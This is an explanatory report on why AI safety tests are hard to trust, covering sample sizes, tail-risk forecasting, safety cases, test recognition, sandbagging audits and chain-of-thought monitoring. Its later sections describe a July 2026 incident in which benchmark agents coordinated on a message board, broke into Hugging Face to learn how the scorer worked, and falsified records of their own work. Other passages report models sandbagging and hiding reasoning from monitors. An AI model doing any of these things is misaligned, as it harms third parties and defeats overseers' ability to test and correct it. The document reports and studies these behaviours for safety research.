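Chance also affects test results, especially when each run is expensive. AISI's simulated company attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, each with up to 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10.

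Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. The uncertainty is usually expressed as an exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version.

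The newer version was probably better, but these counts are only part of the evidence. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier version had never finished it. AISI had warned against concluding much from the earlier version's failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part.

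The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate may not matter much to someone worried about attacks, because an attacker who can try again only needs to succeed once. With a 30% chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, although a real defender might notice the failed attempts. The first version's three successes showed that it could complete the attack, which no earlier model had done in AISI's tests.

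### Failures too rare to see in a test

Many of the failures that worry developers are very rare, such as a model giving usable help with a weapon after refusing thousands of similar requests. Testers hope to see no such failures, and they need to know how strong the evidence of safety is when they see none.

Suppose that each use of a model goes badly wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n test runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they all go well, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

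The table applies the rule to a model that people use ten million times a day.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below these upper bounds, or even zero. We can't tell from ten thousand clean runs whether a model never fails or fails 3,000 times a day. Even thirty million clean runs only limit the expected number of failures to one a day, and at that rate the model would fail at least once on about 63% of days. Whether a failure rate is tolerable depends on the type of failure, because a developer can accept 3,000 rude answers a day but not 3,000 working recipes for a nerve agent.

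The rule also helps interpret small tests of tendencies. Astra never took the forbidden shortcut in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. If a test like that had 100 independent trials, a model that takes the shortcut 3% of the time could still avoid it in every trial.

The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use, which is usually its weakest assumption. If testers run the same 100 prompts a hundred times each, they have 10,000 runs but have learned little about how the model responds to other prompts. Real users bring languages, documents and tools that the testers didn't think of, and some search for prompts that make the model fail. The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If either assumption is wrong, the true failure rate can be far higher than 3/n.

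### Forecasting from small samples

Thirty million test runs would be impractical for most harms, particularly if an expert has to check the answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from fewer runs. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each query produces the harmful output, even when that probability is tiny, instead of recording a pass or a fail.

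They then looked at the queries with the highest probabilities. With 1,000 queries, a tester can measure how the probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%. If the rise follows a regular pattern, the tester can extend that pattern to the worst 0.001%, roughly the worst query to expect among 100,000.

To find the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that among the highest scores the points should fall close to a straight line:

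ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for s, and convert s back into a probability.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance so they could make a forecast from a small part of the set and check it against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

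They also tested whether different instructions from a business customer might lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may choose differently when it's doing a real job.

A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of ten can still warn a developer that a dangerous answer will probably appear within the first week, in time to fix the problem before release. It's much less useful as a guarantee. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, while a developer with 10,000 test queries and ten million uses a day would have to extrapolate by a factor of more than 300,000 to cover one year. They also drew the test queries and the "real" queries from the same source and left out attackers who adapt to the model's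 answers. Their method reduces the problem of sample size, but the tests must still resemble actual use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of test runs needed. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original would give the same answers. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 runs of the original with no harmful answers would only give an upper bound of 6 in 1,000. The method estimates the risk for one query at a time, so testers still have to guess which queries people will send.

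### Arguing from failed tests to safety

Developers have often justified a release by arguing that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. Developers who use it don't need to show that the model is well-behaved or that its filters work, but the argument relies almost entirely on the model having failed tests of dangerous abilities.

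*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full safety argument about cyberattacks, along with the reasons each step might fail, called defeaters. The developer first lists the ways someone could use the model to cause harm and picks out the easiest ones. One example is a person with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The reasoning is that if the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it's unlikely to help with harder ones.

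That inference is less reliable for AI than for people. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard, so a model could fail the "easy" attack and manage a harder one. Some methods of attack are also secret. For entirely new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer instead of tests, expecting it to watch for them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. That may be too slow, and the developer has strong commercial reasons to avoid withdrawing a model.

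The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack, and sets the score that would cause concern. In the template, these are puzzles that require the model to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer can learn little from the scores without knowing how people of different skill levels do on the same puzzles. Goemans and colleagues worry that commercial pressure could lead developers to pick tasks that the model does badly. They add that separate scores may not show what a model can do when it combines several skills. Proxies can also overstate the danger, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests.

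Finally, the developer has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability. For threats from sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. That standard is now very hard to meet in cybersecurity, because all ten models tested on AISI's set of security tasks were still improving when the budget ran out. A government with a private collection of software flaws could also fine-tune a model better than the testers can. The template allows for this by setting the threshold low enough that some missed ability wouldn't matter. The developer must separately rule out sandbagging.

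Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against the company. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini's test results showed it lacked them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the argument. They judged that Gemini's test failures gave moderate support to the claim that it couldn't reliably do those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use, where it might have other tools, a memory and more context.

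The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with no deception involved. If a model with access to important systems could cause something similar, even a perfect test of stealth wouldn't show that it was safe. Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's case by the standard of a real release decision, though they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one or meant it as research.

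*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case but relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. It finds that many of the defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument on its own matter less once the case has other support. Developers also seem to be moving towards relying on safeguards. OpenAI can no longer claim that Astra is unable to help with serious cyberattacks, so it has to show that its safeguards work. Developers can still make inability arguments about higher capability levels. For example, Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 can't replace the world's best weapons scientists.

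### Can a test ever rule a danger out?

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that more or better behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there's no principled way to know that the elicitation was good enough. They also doubt that testers can forecast the next model's abilities. Developers hope to see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives, but the signs and the ability could appear together, or too close together for a test to fall between them.

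Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse. Testers only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could possibly do. A developer's testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse and the ability to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a well-funded state. If a model acts on its own, testers can't use a human attacker's skill as the standard, and the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

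*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* partly agrees with Barnett and Thiergart. It states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", and that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. The word "yet" leaves open the possibility of better methods, whereas they think the limit is inherent in the whole approach.

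A failed test can't prove inability, but developers and governments rarely have proof and must act on probabilities. A model that scores far below the threshold, shows no improvement with ten times the budget and still fails when several independent teams test it is probably unable to do the task, at least with the tools available at the time. A model that falls just short after one team's brief effort may well be able to do it. Both would appear as failures in a simple table of results, so reports need to give the margin, budget and effort alongside the score.

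Tests are also much better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out, and confirmation is often enough to act on. After AISI saw Mythos Preview take over a weakly defended network, it could advise organisations to install security updates, tighten access controls and keep thorough logs, without knowing the upper limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept this use. They think tests can guide safeguards, give governments shared evidence to argue over and mark the latest point at which someone must act, but they object to making tests the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe.

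## Can a test be trusted when the model recognises it as a test?

A test of a model's tendencies is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel with psychology experiments, where people may change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would pass every test it recognised, and the developer would learn very little from the results about how it behaves with real users.

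A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use, because it may think that nothing it does in a simulation can hurt anyone. In a test of ability, a success still proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean that it held back.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. Researchers need evidence of that beyond what the model says, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and one that mentions the test may still behave as it otherwise would.

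To measure recognition, researchers show a model the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest scores in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks).

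Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, many from newer tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat that company's older ones. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked about the motive behind two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called them tests, but it called about nine in ten of the same transcripts tests when asked where they came from.

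Asking the question gives the model a hint, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

Testers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This gives a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing that down. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming (secretly working against the people in charge). They also report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

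It's harder to show that awareness changes behaviour. Comparing runs where a model mentions being tested with runs where it doesn't isn't enough, because the more obvious tests may also be the least likely to elicit bad behaviour. A better experiment keeps the scenario the same and changes only the model's awareness of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem, Hua and colleagues, and Anthropic have each done this by altering the internal activity associated with awareness, and Li and colleagues report that the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result. The effect therefore exists in at least some models, but its size has to be measured for each model and test.

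### What outside testers concluded about GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

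These rates don't rise steadily from one model to the next. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo had earlier measured 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5 differ by 15 percentage points, so a rate from one round of testing is a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't "substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment or misalignment, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

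Some arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of all tests. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in tests = rate in real use × (1 − r)

If the model recognises half of the tests, a test result of 0.17% corresponds to 0.34% in real use, which is still low. If it recognises 99% of them but mentions this in only half of those cases, the same result corresponds to 17%. Nobody has shown that Astra behaves like this, but the chain of thought can't rule it out, because it gives only a lower bound on the share of tests the model recognises.

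Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026, in a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo's statement about Astra covered only what its own tests for deception and sabotage could show, which is narrower than some accounts suggest. Rodriguez, for example, said in a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours that the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but AISI did report definite findings.

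AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult security challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering them malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI later reported that Astra attacked outside projects in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In a separate test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

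Bad behaviour in a test is also harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes noticed real errors in the simulation. AISI says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the test is notably weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But a model that is careless with anything it believes is fake is still dangerous if it can be mistaken, and in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their instructions.

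OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Six days after the release, it added to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends this kind of restraint, arguing that tests can remain informative when models recognise them, as long as developers limit the claims they draw from the results. OpenAI has good evidence that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its tests, but weaker evidence that Astra would do so everywhere.

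*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the LessWrong forum, is more sceptical and doesn't rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour. It particularly questions the honeypot test, in which Astra never took the forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's own analysis partly answers this. Astra's chain of thought in that test was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol's was also about how the testers had built the trap. That suggests Astra didn't pass by spotting the trap, but only if its chain of thought accurately records its reasoning.

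### Written reasoning has become weaker evidence

Astra's chain of thought is a less reliable record than those of earlier models, partly because Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra solves half of the competition maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, with no written working. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's estimate may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training.

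Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol. OpenAI gave models problems and instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chains of thought were of similar, moderate length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, OpenAI asked the models to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and then gave the right answer.

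OpenAI then instructed Astra to attack the honeypot, to test whether a monitor, a second model that looks for misconduct, could still catch it. When Astra didn't know about the monitor, one that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

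Watching a model's actions is much less useful against sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor built to find sandbagging in the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

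These results show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI hasn't reported it sandbagging without being told to. Astra also seems unable to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When OpenAI gave it secret maths problems that needed written working, a monitor with full access always noticed. The danger is therefore greatest for misconduct that takes little reasoning, which may include deliberately answering a question wrongly.

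OpenAI hasn't found the cause. It's fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its chain of thought. Doing so could have taught the model to hide things. Forkast reported that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams had publicly said they were deeply concerned about the decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings underline the need for ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

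### An auditing game for sandbagging

There is some evidence of models sandbagging without direct instruction. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming in tests to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Goals that the testers wrote into the prompt significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so this result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would sandbag in ordinary tests.

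*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at AISI and its partners, held to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model on some tests unless they received a secret trigger. The trigger let the red team prove that the hidden ability was there. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

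In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already trusted, padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

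In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but its confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell too low to count, so it finished with two correct out of five.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised false alarms about harmless models |
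| Trying different prompts to raise the score | Raised some harmless models' scores more than Cedar's |
| Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Pointed correctly to Cedar, but harmless habits also set them off and the team didn't trust them |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, but also improved some harmless ones |
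| Training on an answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak, which did so on one kind of task |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Recovered nothing |

The most successful method was training on a single correct answer. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. They think this result would have convinced the team. The secret trigger raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training overstated what Oak had been hiding. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

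A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how capable the model is, and may not need to establish whether it was holding back. If training raises the score of a model that wasn't holding back, the developer might apply stronger safeguards than necessary, which is usually less serious than missing a dangerous ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging, although detecting it remains an unsolved problem.

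The method requires correct answers to train on and permission to train the model. In the game, the answers came from Claude Opus 4, which was stronger than any of the five models tested. A developer testing the world's most capable model has no stronger one to copy from, so experts would have to write the answers, and for some dangerous tasks nobody may know them. The full abilities of the models in the game may also have been unusually easy to bring out, because the red team had trained them to respond to a trigger. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist the method more, or it might reveal the sandbagging in its chain of thought. With five models in the main game and one blue team, Taylor and colleagues can't estimate how often any method would work.

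### Making tests harder to recognise

Another approach is to build tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. When a judge model was shown the real ending alongside Astra's, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

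Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. Sol did so in 2.8%. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

Unstated awareness of being tested could still explain the drop in flagged misconduct. OpenAI's monitor judged the models by their chains of thought, where Astra writes less and reveals less than Sol, so some of the drop may come from misconduct that the monitor couldn't see. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from that of outside users.

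Testers can also make invented scenarios more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which one model plays the user and the surroundings while testers watch how another behaves. Before each step, a copy of the tested model criticises the draft of that step and picks the version that looks most like real use. The researchers then showed pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, to the tested model and asked it which was more realistic.

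| Tested model | Test judged more realistic, ordinary method | Test judged more realistic, improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models still picked the real transcript most of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so in 93% of pairs. But the extra realism changed what the tests found. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the ordinary tests asked bluntly for something harmful, but it often complied when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests, partly because they rarely created the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic action without being asked. The realistic tests also drifted further from what the testers had meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5.

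Ahlqvist and colleagues compared this with using a similar amount of computing on longer tests. The longer tests revealed more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. A tester who wants to find as many faults as possible would do better with the longer tests, while one who suspects that the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test has more reason to prioritise realism.

### Looking inside the model

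Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity, without asking the model or reading what it writes. Li and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues used probes to detect it in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. A probe could show that a model recognises a test even if its output never mentions it. But the auditing game gives reason not to rely on probes alone, since harmless habits also triggered them and the blue team struggled to tell which readings were reliable.

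Developers can suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested, then run the same test again. If the model behaves worse, the original result overstated how well it behaves. If its behaviour doesn't change, that's reassuring, provided that the intervention removed the awareness and left the rest of the model alone. Both conditions are hard to check, because researchers have to identify the relevant activity from examples and may capture only part of it, or something else as well.

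This work requires access to the model's internals. Developers have it for their own models, but outside testers usually see only what a closed model writes and does. Apollo's main evidence of Astra's awareness was the model's chain of thought, which testers could read for two days.

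## Does testing before release come too late?

A test just before release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous well before the public gets it. Developers use new models internally, often to help build the next ones, and a model used this way could sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. It could also misbehave during training. And if someone steals the weights, a later decision not to release the model won't stop the thief from using it.

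METR compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before anyone uses the results. It also objected to secrecy, arguing that if a company announces a model only at release, the public has already been exposed to the risk without knowing or agreeing.

Companies have differed on how much testing should come before internal use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) records three answers on when outside safety tests finish: before broad internal deployment, after it, and only some of them before it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 with Californian and European law in mind, applies to models the company has released and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler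 introduced in November also ties government review to a model's first release.

### Why a check at release still matters

Release exposes a model to far more people, including some who want to misuse it. A company knows who its staff are and can read their logs, but a public service may have millions of users the company knows little about. Outsiders can also easily see when a model is released, so a government can enforce a rule about release more easily than a rule about what happens inside a company.

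Whether testing before release comes too late also depends on how the company releases the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI already has systems for taking down models it serves to the public. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the filters and train the model to stop refusing, and the company can't recall the copies. Tests before a release of weights therefore need to cover what the model can do after someone has modified it.

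So there's a good case for keeping the check at release, but that check does nothing about the risks that arise before release. One of those risks became real during a test in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

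In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, and intended each one to work alone in its own sandbox. But the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw couldn't be exploited. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so they noticed other agents at work.

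On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up the message board that the others later used. About 1,200 agents had joined it by 13 July, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into another company's systems mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. An earlier explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI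 hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

This motive is in some ways more worrying than the search for answers, because a tester can remove an answer key, but any test has some method of scoring that a model may try to influence. The agents apparently weren't trying to harm Hugging Face, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

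The models also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. This is a problem for any test in which people judge a model by reading its transcripts.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and describe those agents as often unreliable. Some of the activity was also missing from their data. The counts are therefore approximate. The conclusion about motive is better supported than if it relied on a single chain of thought, because the messages between the agents under investigation and the projects those agents spent their time on also support it.

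OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

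California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure may include much less serious events.

### How the test created the danger

Most of OpenAI's choices made sense for a security capability evaluation, which means telling a model to break into things with its safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one involved was a research model used only internally. Wijk and colleagues describe that model as highly persistent. Persistence helps with difficult tasks, but it also means the model will spend longer looking for another way to pass when a task is impossible.

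OpenAI's technical report also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. A model can therefore be more dangerous during a test than after release, when its safeguards are on. A review before release wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the main model was for internal use only.

The problem extends beyond one company's mistake with one benchmark. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. The models broke into three organisations because the tests were misconfigured. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI also acknowledged incidents involving AISI and Irregular, which it said were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

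The obvious remedy is to disconnect the tests from the internet. OpenAI has now disconnected its frontier training, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), and the models instead use a large collection of stored web pages and simulated websites. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

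Isolation is difficult in practice because thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting data centres off completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's version is less drastic because it cuts off the models' computing clusters and leaves the researchers where they are.

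Simulated tools can also make tests less reliable. Inconsistencies in them can reveal to a model that it is being tested, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, and this may change how the model behaves. Connecting the model to live tools makes a test more convincing but puts strangers at risk.

Testing in isolation seems a fairly easy choice for dangerous abilities, because a model that breaks into a realistic copy of a network has shown the ability without harming a real victim. Isolation weakens tests of a model's tendencies more. Developers can partly make up for this by watching how models behave in real work with the safeguards on, but they have to let the models start that work first.

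### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI responded by moving some of the checks to before and during training. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case.

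The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines. Under these, developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and decide in advance what rate would block a training run. They should keep records that agents can't alter, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and have a system that automatically pauses a run when something looks seriously wrong. Several of these measures closely match what went wrong in July. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't settle when a model is safe enough for staff or customers to use.

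OpenAI addressed those later decisions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The paper divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider the model together with its safeguards, because what counts as safe enough depends on what the model can access.

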